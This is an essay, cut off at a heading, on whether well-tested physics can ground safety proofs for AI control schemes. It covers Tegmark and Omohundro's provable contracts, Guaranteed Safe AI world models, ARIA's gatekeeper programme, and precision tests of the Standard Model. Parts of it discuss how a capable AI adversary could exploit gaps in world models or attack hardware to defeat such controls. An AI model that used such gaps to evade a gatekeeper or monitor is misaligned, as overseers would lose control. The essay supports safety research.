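# Whether well-tested fundamental physics can ground safety proofs about macroscopic outcomes

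## The argument that physics can anchor a safety proof

Proposals for provably safe AI aim to control powerful AI systems by mathematical proof. Their proponents distrust testing because it can miss faults, so they want each system or dangerous action to come with a proof that it cannot lead to certain harms. Programs suit this approach because they are already mathematical objects. But most harms happen in the physical world, and a proof about a pump, a lock or a DNA synthesizer must start from a description of matter. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argue that the laws of physics can supply that description, because no adversary can break those laws. Critics reply that nobody can calculate from the laws what a real device will do, and that every simplification made in going from atoms to a device relies on a judgement that no proof has checked.

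### What a safety proof is about

A water tank holds 100 litres and fills through a valve. A controller measures the volume of water once a second. It opens the valve for one second if the tank contains 98 litres or less, and keeps it shut otherwise. An engineer wants to show that the tank never overflows.

She first writes down how the tank behaves. An open valve lets in at most 2 litres a second, a shut valve lets in nothing, no water enters any other way, the readings are exact, and the tank starts with at most 100 litres. This list is her *world model*, the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that the proof is about. Her *specification*, the formal statement of which outcomes count as safe, is that the volume never exceeds 100 litres.

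The proof is a short induction. Suppose the tank holds at most 100 litres at one reading. If it holds 98 or less, one second with the valve open brings it to at most 98 + 2 = 100. If it holds more than 98, the valve stays shut and the volume does not rise. So the tank holds at most 100 litres at the next reading, and at every reading after that. A *verifier* is a program that checks each of these steps, so nobody has to trust whoever found them. In general, a *safety proof* is a mathematical derivation showing that a system, as described in a model, never enters a state defined as unsafe, or does so with at most a stated probability.

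If grit keeps the valve from closing fully, the tank overflows even though every step of the proof is correct, because the proof assumed that the valve shuts. The engineer can improve her model, for instance by allowing the readings to be off by 1 litre and lowering the threshold to 97, and the induction works again. But each improvement adds a claim about real valves and sensors, and the verifier checks only that the conclusion follows from these claims, not that they are true.

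We can therefore extend a proof from a model to a real tank only with support from outside the proof. In ordinary engineering, that support comes from testing, experience and a generous safety margin. The case for physics starts from the idea that these will not be enough against an opponent who searches for a situation the engineers overlooked.

### The case that Tegmark and Omohundro make

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call for designs that stay safe even against an adversary far more intelligent than the designers. In their scheme, an AI may write the programs and find the proofs, while humans keep control of the specification and the proof checker. Humans can then trust the result without trusting the AI, because checking a proof is vastly easier than finding one. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python.

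They extend the scheme from software to hardware. What they call a "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. They want such contracts to govern drones, graphics processors, factories and laboratory machines. They write that "it is provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract", so enforcement would not depend on courts or penalties.

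They also argue that only proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so, they reason, a safety property that has no proof must have some way of failing, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is right for a program on an idealised machine, since the axioms fix exactly what the machine can do. The inference is weaker for a physical device. There, the lack of a proof shows only that *some* world consistent with the engineer's axioms contains a failure, and the axioms may omit the fact that makes the real device safe. If the line about shut valves were removed from the tank model, the proof would be lost, but the valve would still work. How much a missing proof reveals depends on how completely the axioms describe the device, so the argument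 needs physics to supply that description.

Omohundro wrote, in reply to readers of the paper, that mathematical proof and the laws of physics are the only two absolute guarantees. Tegmark (2023) took the same position in a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, where he said that by "provable" he meant "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics", not merely persuasive to a judge. The demonstration in his talk was more modest. A neural network learned to add binary numbers, an automated tool extracted the method as Python code, and the verification language Dafny then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers the network never saw in training. This is evidence for the half of the programme that deals with code, but the proof is about arithmetic and does not involve any physical system.

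### The argument in five steps

Tegmark and Omohundro do not lay their reasoning out in numbered form. To get from physical law to a guarantee about a device, it needs at least the following:

1. Physicists know the laws that govern the matter of which devices and attackers consist.
2. Every agent, however intelligent, obeys those laws.
3. What happens to macroscopic objects follows from the laws together with the starting state.
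4. Engineers can model a device in a way that the laws justify, so that the model leaves out nothing relevant that the device can do.
5. A proof in that model therefore binds the real device, whoever attacks it.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson disputes premise 1 on the grounds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets. This objection is strong for biology but much weaker for the underlying physics, because the Core Theory (the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity for weak gravity) is the accepted account of everyday matter. A defender of premise 1 therefore needs "the laws" to mean the Core Theory, but then the missing rules of biology become a problem for premise 4.

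Nobody seriously disputes premise 2, but it excludes very little. A burglar picking a lock obeys the laws of physics, and so does a virus killing its host. Physical law restrains an adversary only where it forbids the harm itself, or where someone has shown that a particular device leaves no physically possible way to cause the harm. Premise 2 does set an outer limit on the *adversary class*, the set of attackers and actions against which a proof claims to hold. Replying to comments on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro accepted that every formal security claim is relative to such a class. For the most secure infrastructure, he proposed using the widest class available and proving security against any agent that obeys the laws of physics.

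Premise 3 combines a claim about the world with a claim about what people can do. Outcomes may well follow from the laws and the starting state (in quantum theory, with probabilities), and critics mostly grant this. But they deny that anyone can work out the outcome, which they think a proof requires. Dickson argues in his essay that software would have great difficulty obtaining models and data about initial conditions accurate enough for strong guarantees in the real world. Other objections concern the amount of computation and the growth of small errors in chaotic systems. Omohundro replies, in the same exchange of comments, that nobody needs to simulate the device. A proof can use an *enclosure*, a set of states that provably contains everything the modelled system can reach, and show that it contains no unsafe states. If he is right, the argument needs only a weaker premise 3, in which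 the laws limit the outcome without anybody having to predict it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which its proponents Tegmark and Omohundro include among their open challenge problems. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a classical or quantum computation, and that a key challenge is to bound the approximation errors and turn them into practical bounds on behaviour. They would like somebody to formalise the whole hierarchy of approximations that physicists use. Omohundro illustrates what can go wrong with a steel beam. Mechanical engineers have good models of how beams bend, but an adversary who tampers with the manufacture can produce a beam to which the model no longer applies. Omohundro says the attacker has influenced a deeper level of physics than the one in the engineer's equations. Zac Hatfield-Dodds challenges the premise with an example from biology.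 In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that proving things about the safety of DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology and quantum chemistry.

Step 5, the conclusion, also assumes that the physical device matches the model, starts in a state the model covers, and stays within the conditions for which the model holds. Attacks that use heat, radiation or electrical interference target this assumption, changing the device while leaving the proof intact. The argument also depends on the specification, and physics cannot correct one that names the wrong outcome. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the Goldhaber and Omohundro post, argues that safety is a property of a whole system with its social and technical surroundings, so a device can fully meet its specification and still contribute to a disaster.

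### Three ways physics could do the grounding

"Grounded in physics" can mean at least three quite different things, and the five premises carry different loads in each.

*Derivation* starts from the fundamental laws and calculates the outcome. For the tank, this means writing down the state of every atom in the water, the valve and the controller, and solving the equations for as long as the tank is in use. The engineer's model is then unnecessary. Derivation depends on premise 3 in its most demanding form, and the objections about initial conditions and the amount of computation required apply to it directly.

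*Layering* keeps the engineer's model and justifies it with more fundamental physics. Fluid dynamics limits how much water can pass through an opening of a given width at a given pressure. The physics of materials limits how far the seal deforms, and atomic physics explains the material's properties. Each layer replaces a detailed description with a simpler one, and each replacement needs a proved limit on the error it introduces. This spells out premise 4. If even one layer lacks such a proof, the safety proof fails, however well physicists have confirmed the fundamental laws.

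*Exclusion* uses a general law to rule out an outcome without following the process. Suppose the empty 100-litre tank fills only from a sealed reservoir containing 90 litres of water. The tank cannot overflow with water, whatever the valve does and whoever controls it, because matter is conserved and there is not enough water. This argument depends almost entirely on premises 1 and 2. It also requires that the boundary hold, since adding water from a garden hose would be consistent with conservation. And because the law concerns mass while the specification concerns volume, the engineer needs to know how much water can expand. It expands by about nine per cent on freezing, which takes 90 litres to roughly 98. The argument would fail for a 95-litre reservoir, because that much water would exceed 100 litres if it froze.

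This distinction matters for reading the proponents, because they compare their devices to cases of a different kind. Tegmark and Omohundro write that hardware built to run only approved code cannot run other code, just as the universe cannot contain a perpetual-motion machine or a craft that travels faster than light. General laws forbid both in any machine, so nobody needs to examine the blueprint. No such law prevents a transistor from switching at the wrong moment. A guarantee about a processor depends on its layout, materials, temperature and voltage, so it needs layering. The comparison does hold for an adversary that consists purely of software, because the hardware's limits act as laws of nature for it, and Tegmark and Omohundro restrict the comparison to that case. It does not cover an adversary with a laser, a soldering iron, or a program that disturbs the circuit electrically.

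The proponents mostly plan to connect physics to safety proofs in layers. Goldhaber and Omohundro want mechanical, electrical and chemical engineering each to be "formally codified and grounded in fundamental physics", so that engineers can prove properties of their designs. Omohundro accurately says that engineers' rules are already quite formal and that there are *heuristic* arguments for their basis in physics. Premise 4 assumes that these heuristic arguments can be turned into theorems.

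### Physics in the Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put the idea into a wider framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the authors. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee from a verifier that it satisfies a specification relative to a world model. The world model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of including too much. The authors then rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it succeeded:

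- Level 0: no explicit model; assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the system's construction.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3: causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models that are formally verified as "sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws".
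- Level 5: no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

So the second-highest level of the scale is tied to fundamental physics. A footnote defines "sound abstraction" using the detailed dynamics *f*, the simplified dynamics *g*, and the relation *a* that links each detailed state to its simplified descriptions. The abstraction is sound if every result of applying *f* and then *a* is also a possible result of applying *a* and then *g*. In the tank example, if all the molecules move for a second and the result is then described in litres, that description must be one that the litre model permits. The abstraction is still sound if the litre model also permits outcomes that the molecules cannot produce, but the proof may then fail to exclude an overflow.

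Dalrymple and colleagues call the physical route "very ambitious". They grant that physics is unfinished but see good reason to think that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains; quantum gravity, for instance, appears irrelevant to present AI systems. They propose verifying the system relative to those theories and adding to the specification that nothing moves it outside the domain where they hold. This covers part of the hidden assumption in step 5, but the added condition must also be proved. The main obstacle they name is the immense computational complexity of producing and verifying such models. To address it, they suggest building models out of approximate modules, as science does when it treats a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms and atoms as elementary particles.

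They refer the reader to Tegmark and Omohundro for the details of that modular approach, but that paper lists the hierarchy of approximations as a challenge problem, as noted above. The two papers state clearly what a physics-based world model would have to be, but neither derives even one layer from the layer beneath it. The scale is also looser than its wording suggests. The first paper places models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, at Level 4 or 5. Such models are often excellent, but writing a model carefully does not formally verify it against fundamental law.

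In a footnote to the same passage, Dalrymple and colleagues write that even a perfect model of physical dynamics is insufficient for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells, which are part of the initial conditions and can't be deduced from the laws of physics. Those facts have to come from data and observation, handled with both *Bayesian* uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and *Knightian* uncertainty, for cases where no probability is justified and the proof must cover every possibility in a set. Dalrymple and colleagues thus accept much of Dickson's complaint about initial conditions. For any specification that mentions people, Level 4 rests on biological measurements as well as physics.

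They give three answers to the objection that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model accurately. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, any other safety strategy also relies on beliefs about the world but leaves them unstated. Third, if an AI can execute complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models are possible. The third answer is the weakest. An attacker needs only one plan that works, can choose a route along which the world is predictable, and can correct course on the way. A defender's model has to cover every route, including those the attacker picks because the model is inaccurate there.

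### Models that experts write

If no one has derived a device's behaviour from physics, its designers can still write the best model they know and state how far they trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that a proof shows the system safe in the model for *n* steps. Then one should believe that the real system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, the tank's guarantee is about 92 per cent after a day and about 55 per cent after a week. The formula does not show how to obtain ε, and an adversary makes a small ε harder to justify, since he will try to bring about the conditions under which the model errs. Omohundro holds that ordinary probability suffices for uncertain events that an adversary cannot affect, but that seemingly random events that an adversary can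 influence need separate treatment. A physical foundation is attractive because it would justify a small ε on grounds that no attacker can alter.

The largest public effort using expert-written models is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's page *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs into a *gatekeeper* that would let another AI's proposals through only with a guarantee. Frontier AI was to help domain experts build the models. ARIA aimed for the kind of quantitative assurance that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

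For example, a funded team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described. A model of delayed shipments and spoiled batches is credible because it is based on what people in the industry know, and quantum electrodynamics would add nothing to it.

*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann 2026), the second version of the programme's thesis, keeps this orientation. AI agents and human experts develop the models together in a common mathematical language that can express discrete, continuous, random and undetermined behaviour, as well as Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, says that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and surrounding assumptions, so humans must audit those. She also wants monitors that compare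 observations with the model while the system runs, so that grit in a valve shows up as a discrepancy, ideally before the tank is full.

The programme has changed course since it began in 2024. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, said he had stopped the part that would have funded a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the needed abilities to arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to the mathematical toolkit instead. Dalrymple has since become technical adviser. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and turned its demonstrations towards cybersecurity. The first-round projects will still run to completion. Ammann adds that international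 agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

At the time of the interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections to power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This choice makes it easier for the model to match the real system, because a firewall's rules are code and its specification concerns messages. But the rules still run on physical hardware, and Ammann says formal methods cannot yet handle systems whose behaviour depends on microelectronics and physical dynamics.

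## How well the laws of everyday matter are confirmed

The case for physics-based safety proofs starts from the premise that physicists know the laws governing the matter in devices and attackers. When Dickson disputed this, Omohundro replied in the comments under Dickson's essay that we have "a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws of physics", relying on a paper by the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll's claim is narrower than Omohundro's, but he also gives reasons to trust the laws in untested situations.

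### What Carroll claims

Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that the laws of physics underlying everyday life are completely known at one level of description. The everyday world *supervenes* on particles and fields if nothing in it could differ unless they differed too.

Quantum field theory describes particles as excitations of fields that fill space. The Core Theory contains the matter fields (electrons, quarks, neutrinos and their heavier relatives), the electromagnetic, weak and strong force fields, the Higgs field, and gravity. One formula combines them and gives the probability that any configuration of the fields turns into any other. At ordinary temperatures the description is much simpler, because heavy particles decay, neutrinos pass through matter almost without effect, and quarks stay bound inside protons and neutrons. Leaving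 aside nuclear reactions, everyday objects consist of electrons and about 254 kinds of stable nuclei, which interact through electromagnetism and gravity.

Carroll trusts this theory under two conditions. First, gravity must be weak, which excludes black holes, the very early universe and perhaps neutron stars. Second, particles must collide with energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV), measured in their common rest frame. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt. The limit applies to the energy per particle, so a heavy lorry is no closer to it than a pebble at the same speed.

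| Process or limit | Energy per particle (eV) |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Binding of the electron in a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Carroll's generous limit for everyday life | 10⁹ |
| Limit up to which he trusts the Core Theory | 10¹¹ |

Particle accelerators set the upper limit on the energies that physicists have explored. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collide at about 10¹³ eV, but their constituents share that energy, so Carroll puts the limit for individual particles at 10¹¹ eV.

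He does not claim that physics is nearly finished, which dark matter alone would refute. He also does not think that the Core Theory helps much with psychology or economics. He says he has no proof that the theory suffices, even for everyday life, because science can only offer good reasons.

### Why unknown physics should not matter at low energies

Carroll's reasons depend on the idea of an *effective theory*, which is accurate within a stated range of energies or sizes and does not depend on the details of the underlying physics. One example is Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak force, later extended to the decay of the muon, a short-lived particle about 200 times as heavy as the electron. The theory treated the decay as an event at a single point, with a strength given by one constant, *G*. In the Standard Model, a heavy particle called the W boson carries the force. At energies far below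 the W boson's mass *M*, as Gorringe (2026) explains in *Precision Muon Physics*, the modern description reduces to Fermi's, with *G* = √2 *g*²/8*M*², where *g* is the strength with which the W boson couples to matter. Physicists could therefore measure *G* and calculate decays without knowing that the W boson exists. The W boson is about 760 times as heavy as the muon, so the effects that Fermi's theory omits are of the order of (1/760)², or two parts in a million.

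The same reasoning applies to physics that nobody has discovered yet. A theorist chooses an energy Λ, leaves out everything that happens above it, and absorbs its influence into the coefficients of a theory for lower energies. For a single field φ, the potential energy then has the form

V(φ) = ½*m*²φ² + *c*₃Λφ³ + *c*₄φ⁴ + *c*₅φ⁵/Λ + *c*₆φ⁶/Λ² + …

In the units physicists use here, every term must have the dimension of energy to the fourth power, and φ has the dimension of energy. Powers of φ above the fourth must therefore be divided by powers of Λ. If the numbers *c* are all around 1, the φ⁵ term is smaller than the φ⁴ term by roughly the ratio of the energy involved to Λ. For a chemical reaction at 10 eV and a Λ of 10¹¹ eV, that ratio is one in ten billion, and the next term is smaller by the same factor. Unknown high-energy physics can change the leading coefficients, but experiments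 measure those anyway.

This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the coefficients *c* are around 1. Carroll calls this a natural expectation, and it holds in the models where theorists know the full theory and can calculate the coefficients. The second is that low-energy physics must take the form of a quantum field theory. The physicist Steven Weinberg argued that it must if quantum mechanics and special relativity hold, distant experiments do not affect each other, and the world contains particle-like excitations at low energies. He called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously, so a proof checker would reject this step in even the best argument for the laws.

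There could still be unknown particles that are light enough to be around us. To affect the matter in a valve, such a particle, X, would have to interact with electrons or nuclei. In quantum field theory, *crossing symmetry* relates the scattering of X off an electron to the annihilation of an electron and its antiparticle into an X and an anti-X. Colliders can therefore make particles that act on ordinary matter. Even if X left no track in the detector, it would give other particles an additional way to decay, which would measurably shorten their lifetimes. Experimenters at CERN's Large Electron–Positron Collider used the decay of the Z boson to count the light particles that interact as neutrinos do, and found 2.9840 ± 0.0082, in line with the three known kinds of neutrino. This excludes further particles lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV that interact with matter at least as strongly as neutrinos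 do. Neutrinos themselves have hardly any effect on matter. Of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a human body in a lifetime, about one interacts with it.

Particles too heavy for accelerators to make must be rare, or astronomers would have noticed their mass. If each particle has a mass of 10¹¹ eV, the Solar System can contain no more than about three per litre.

The remaining possibility is a field whose particles are almost undetectable individually but which adds up to a force between large objects, as gravity does. Experimenters look for such a "fifth force" by measuring the attraction between objects of different composition. At distances above a tenth of a millimetre, any new force must be weaker than gravity. At a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism. At the size of an atom, it could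 be at most a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

Carroll names three ways his argument could fail. The world might not be entirely physical. The outcomes of quantum measurements might follow a hidden pattern instead of being random. Or a force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain could produce it but a cantaloupe made of the same particles could not. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this last possibility carefully, and he sees little motivation to do so.

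### How precise the tests are

The most precise comparison of theory and experiment concerns the electron, which behaves like a tiny magnet. In the units physicists use, the simplest relativistic theory gives the magnet's strength as exactly 1, and the surrounding quantum fields add about a tenth of a per cent. For *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022), Fan, Myers and colleagues kept a single electron in a magnetic field, in a trap cooled to 0.05 degrees above absolute zero. They compared the frequency at which its spin precesses with the frequency at which it circles. Both are proportional to the field, so their ratio doesn't depend on it. The team repeated the measurement at 11 field strengths, without looking at the predicted value, and obtained 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits.

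The prediction is a series in the fine-structure constant α, which measures the strength of electromagnetism and is about 1/137:

*g*/2 = 1 + *C*₂(α/π) + *C*₄(α/π)² + *C*₆(α/π)³ + *C*₈(α/π)⁴ + *C*₁₀(α/π)⁵ + …

Theorists calculate the coefficients and add small contributions from heavier particles and from the strong and weak forces. They also need an independent measurement of α, and the two best ones conflict. A measurement with caesium atoms at Berkeley and one with rubidium atoms in Paris differ by 5.5 standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million tries. Fan and colleagues therefore claim agreement between theory and experiment only to about one part in 10¹², although their own measurement is precise enough for a test ten times sharper. If they assume that the theory is right and calculate α from their electron measurement, the result lies 2.1 standard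 deviations from the Paris value and 3.9 from the Berkeley value. The values of α differ by only about one part in a billion, but at least one of the reported errors is probably too small.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has also worked on molecular simulation, lists further tests in the discussion under Dickson's essay. The charges of the electron and the proton are equal and opposite to one part in 10²¹. This precision matters for large objects because they contain so many charges. If the two charges differed by one part in 10¹⁸, two clouds of hydrogen would repel each other electrically about as strongly as gravity pulls them together. Byrnes also cites helium, whose two electrons interact with each other as well as with the nucleus. Its measured and calculated spectra agree to parts per million without any adjustable parameters, although in one comparison they differ by 1.7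 times the stated experimental uncertainty. Byrnes doesn't consider this difference important, because experimenters often underestimate their errors by this much.

### Two anomalies

Twice in recent decades, precise measurements of simple systems seemed to contradict the Standard Model. One case concerned the size of the proton. In 2010, a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland replaced the electron in hydrogen with a muon. The heavier muon orbits much closer to the proton, so the proton's size affects the muon's energy about 8 million times as much. The team first tuned their laser to the frequency implied by the accepted radius and found no signal. They later found one at a different frequency, which gave a radius of 0.842 femtometres (fm, 10⁻¹⁵ metres) instead of the accepted 0.876 fm. If both values were right, the proton would attract muons and electrons differently, which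 would contradict the Standard Model.

Miller (2026), in *The Proton Radius Puzzle*, considers the matter settled in favour of the smaller radius. The decisive evidence is a new measurement of a spectral line in ordinary hydrogen. Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen*, measured its frequency as 730,690,248,610.79 ± 0.48 kilohertz. With the muonic radius as an input, the Standard Model gives the same value to the last digit, with an uncertainty of 0.23 kilohertz. Calculating the radius from the measured frequency instead gives 0.8406 ± 0.0015 fm, which agrees with the muonic value. *Precision Spectroscopy of 2S-nS Transitions in Atomic Hydrogen* (2026) reports 0.8433 ± 0.0031 fm from other lines, but notes that some earlier hydrogen results still disagree. Experiments that scatter electrons off protons have not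 converged on one value either, and new ones are under way.

Miller adds that physicists could have been less alarmed from the start. The old value had a small uncertainty because 15 measurements were averaged as if they were independent, although 12 of them relied on the same reference line. The other three alone gave 0.868 ± 0.022 fm, not far from the muonic result. The disputed effect was also very small, since the difference between the two radii changes the energy of hydrogen's lowest state by about three parts in 10¹¹.

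The other anomaly was the muon's magnetic moment, which is far more sensitive than the electron's to unknown heavy particles. For about two decades, its measured value was higher than predicted. When Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, confirmed Brookhaven's older measurement, the gap grew to 4.2 standard deviations. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025) reports that the world average of the measurements now has an uncertainty of 124 parts per billion.

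This anomaly disappeared because the prediction changed. The hardest part of the prediction to calculate is the influence of short-lived quarks and gluons around the muon, for which no simple series works. Theorists used to obtain it from data on collisions between electrons and positrons. They can now also calculate it by solving the theory's equations numerically on a grid of points in space and time, a method called lattice calculation. The lattice results are higher than the data-based ones and bring the prediction closer to experiment. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025) adopted them for the reference prediction. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026) reports the latest result from one lattice group, which differs from the measurement by 0.5 standard deviations.

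But the older method still gives a different answer, and recent collision data from the CMD-3 experiment conflict with earlier data of the same kind. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) attributes most of the difference between the two methods to a missing correction in the collision data. The Fermilab team's *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) is more cautious. It finds full agreement with the new prediction but calls for the conflict to be resolved before the comparison is considered firm. In *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025) estimate that the prediction must become four times more precise to match the experiment's precision.

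Both cases support Carroll, since the laws survived and the errors were in measurements or calculations. But his critics can also cite the muon, because specialists were for years mistaken or divided about what the Standard Model predicts for a single particle.

### The dispute under Dickson's essay

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Dickson's essay appeared, offered to bet against Carroll's claim at high odds. He expects that at least one everyday experience will turn out to depend on physics that nobody yet understands, such as the interplay of gravity and quantum theory. His main objection is that nobody knows what the Standard Model predicts about turbulence, manufacturing or the behaviour of most materials, because the calculations are intractable. Nobody would therefore notice if observations in those fields contradicted it.

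Carroll writes that the Core Theory is *compatible* with all known data from everyday life. Omohundro made the stronger claim that it predicts the result of every experiment within its range to very high accuracy, and that any exception would be front-page news. Habryka is right that this goes too far. Physicists have not compared the theory with most experiments in that range, because they cannot calculate what it predicts for them.

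Byrnes defends Carroll on different grounds. He says Habryka's bet could be about whether the fundamental laws are incomplete or about whether people understand all their consequences. Everyone agrees that people don't understand all the consequences. But a new law that changes the behaviour of bulk matter would almost certainly leave traces in precise measurements on atoms or in accelerators. It would also tend to break principles that experimenters have tested even more strictly, such as the equality of charges or the equal speed of all colours of light in a vacuum. So evidence from simple systems also supports the laws in complicated ones, even where nobody can do the calculation. Byrnes is confident that a computer with unlimited power, given only the Standard Model, would calculate the correct freezing point of water.

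I think this answers most of Habryka's objection, but no precision test directly excludes a law that acts only on complicated arrangements of matter and never on a few particles. Carroll illustrates this possibility with a cantaloupe. The argument against such a law is that physicists have found forces to be local wherever they have looked.

Habryka also points to cosmic rays, which reach the Earth every day with energies far above Carroll's limit. Omohundro replies that most carry only 10⁶ to 10⁹ eV. The extreme ones are rare. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina recorded 27 above 5.7 × 10¹⁹ eV between 2004 and 2007, and the most energetic on record, detected in 1991, carried 3.2 × 10²⁰ eV. An adversary would find such particles extremely hard to produce.

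The comparison with Carroll's limit also needs a correction, because that limit applies in the common rest frame of the colliding particles. When a fast proton of energy *E* hits a proton at rest, the energy in that frame is only about √(2*Em*), where *m* is the proton's rest energy of 9.4 × 10⁸ eV. A cosmic ray therefore needs about 10¹⁷ eV to match a collision at the LHC. The 1991 particle had about 3,000 times as much, so its collision energy in the common rest frame was about 60 times that of an LHC collision. Habryka is therefore right that natural collisions sometimes exceed the tested range, and Carroll classes such particles with astrophysics. But a cosmic ray disturbs electronics mainly through the shower of slower particles it creates, which the Core Theory covers. An engineer who forgets cosmic rays has made an omission in the world model rather than an error in the physical laws.

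Omohundro answers that dark matter has no measurable effect on systems on Earth, which fits Carroll's limits on particles that are rare or interact weakly. Dark matter shows that the Core Theory is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the theory fails for valves and processors.

Habryka's historical argument is harder to dismiss. Newton's theory of gravity described the planets so well that its small errors could pass for noise, until relativity revealed a pattern in them. The Core Theory might contain similar errors. Astronomers had noticed Mercury's irregular orbit decades before Einstein, but they first looked for an unseen planet, which rather supports Habryka's point. Carroll uses the same example to show what has changed. Nothing in Newton's law indicated whether it would fail at high speeds, in strong or very weak gravity, or for antimatter. An effective theory like the Core Theory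 lets physicists estimate its errors at each energy. Those estimates hold only if the principles of quantum field theory do, so the risk Habryka describes now lies in that framework rather than in the particular laws.

### Laws that hold only under arranged conditions

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright generalizes this kind of doubt. She argues that experiments confirm the laws of physics only in shielded and carefully arranged settings, and that success there does not justify assuming the same laws govern everything outside. The electron measurement fits her description well, since it required a single particle, a trap near absolute zero and years of work to remove disturbances.

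Carroll's paper contains a reply to Cartwright, though it does not discuss her. If the laws stopped applying outside the laboratory, the cause would have to be either an additional field, which experiments constrain, or a dependence on how matter is arranged, which would violate locality. Someone who follows Cartwright can answer that physicists tested locality in controlled settings too. This is true, but the same objection applies to every general claim in science, and it does not identify where the laws should fail.

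Her view undermines safety proofs less than one might expect, because a secure device is a shielded and arranged setting that its designers can build to resemble the conditions under which the laws have been tested. Problems arise when attackers try to undo that arrangement, or when a specification covers something nobody can shield, such as a hospital or a city.

In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, Adlam (2024) questions another assumption, that large-scale events depend entirely on smaller-scale ones. She argues that the mathematical step from a small-scale description to a large-scale one is reversible except at special points, so quantum field theory does not itself require small-scale events to determine large-scale ones. She presents this as a possibility worth exploring and does not claim to have refuted the usual view. If she were right, a complete account of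 the atoms in a device might still leave out something that affects how the device behaves.

### What a proof writer can take from this

Someone writing a safety proof can use the Core Theory as a set of axioms about what matter is made of and how its parts interact, and can use experimental limits to bound what is still unknown. For example, instead of assuming that there is no fifth force, she can allow for one of up to a millionth of the electromagnetic force between neighbouring atoms and check whether the device stays safe. The chance that the Core Theory fails to hold also does not grow as the device runs, whereas in the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues, a small chance of error at every step weakens the guarantee over time.

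She must also show that the device stays within the theory's range. This looks feasible against a human or artificial attacker, because conditions outside that range are hard to reach. The LHC needs a ring 27 kilometres long, and the nearest known black hole is 1,560 light years away. Omohundro proposes calculating how much time and energy an AI would need to leave the range, and equipping infrastructure to detect attempts. He also wants systems that people can update if accepted physics changes. Cosmic rays can occasionally take the device outside the range, so the proof has to tolerate these rare exceptions or show that they are harmless.

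The device's state cannot be derived from the laws alone. Even for hydrogen, the prediction that matched to the last digit required two measured inputs, the proton's radius and the frequency of another spectral line. For a steel valve, the corresponding inputs include its composition, its temperature and every relevant crack.

Confirming the laws also doesn't establish what follows from them. Adlam notes that even if microscopic physics completely determines macroscopic behavior, the assumptions needed to derive that behavior may be too complex for people to write down. Byrnes, who defends Carroll on the physics, says he probably agrees with Habryka about formal verification.

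## Why the laws cannot be run forward to an outcome

An engineer who takes the Core Theory as her axioms could try to derive whether the water tank ever overflows from the state of every particle. Three obstacles would stop her. The calculation needs more computing power than anyone could build, small errors in the starting state can grow until they make the answer unreliable, and nobody can measure the starting state. An infinitely fast computer would remove only the first.

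### The size of a quantum state

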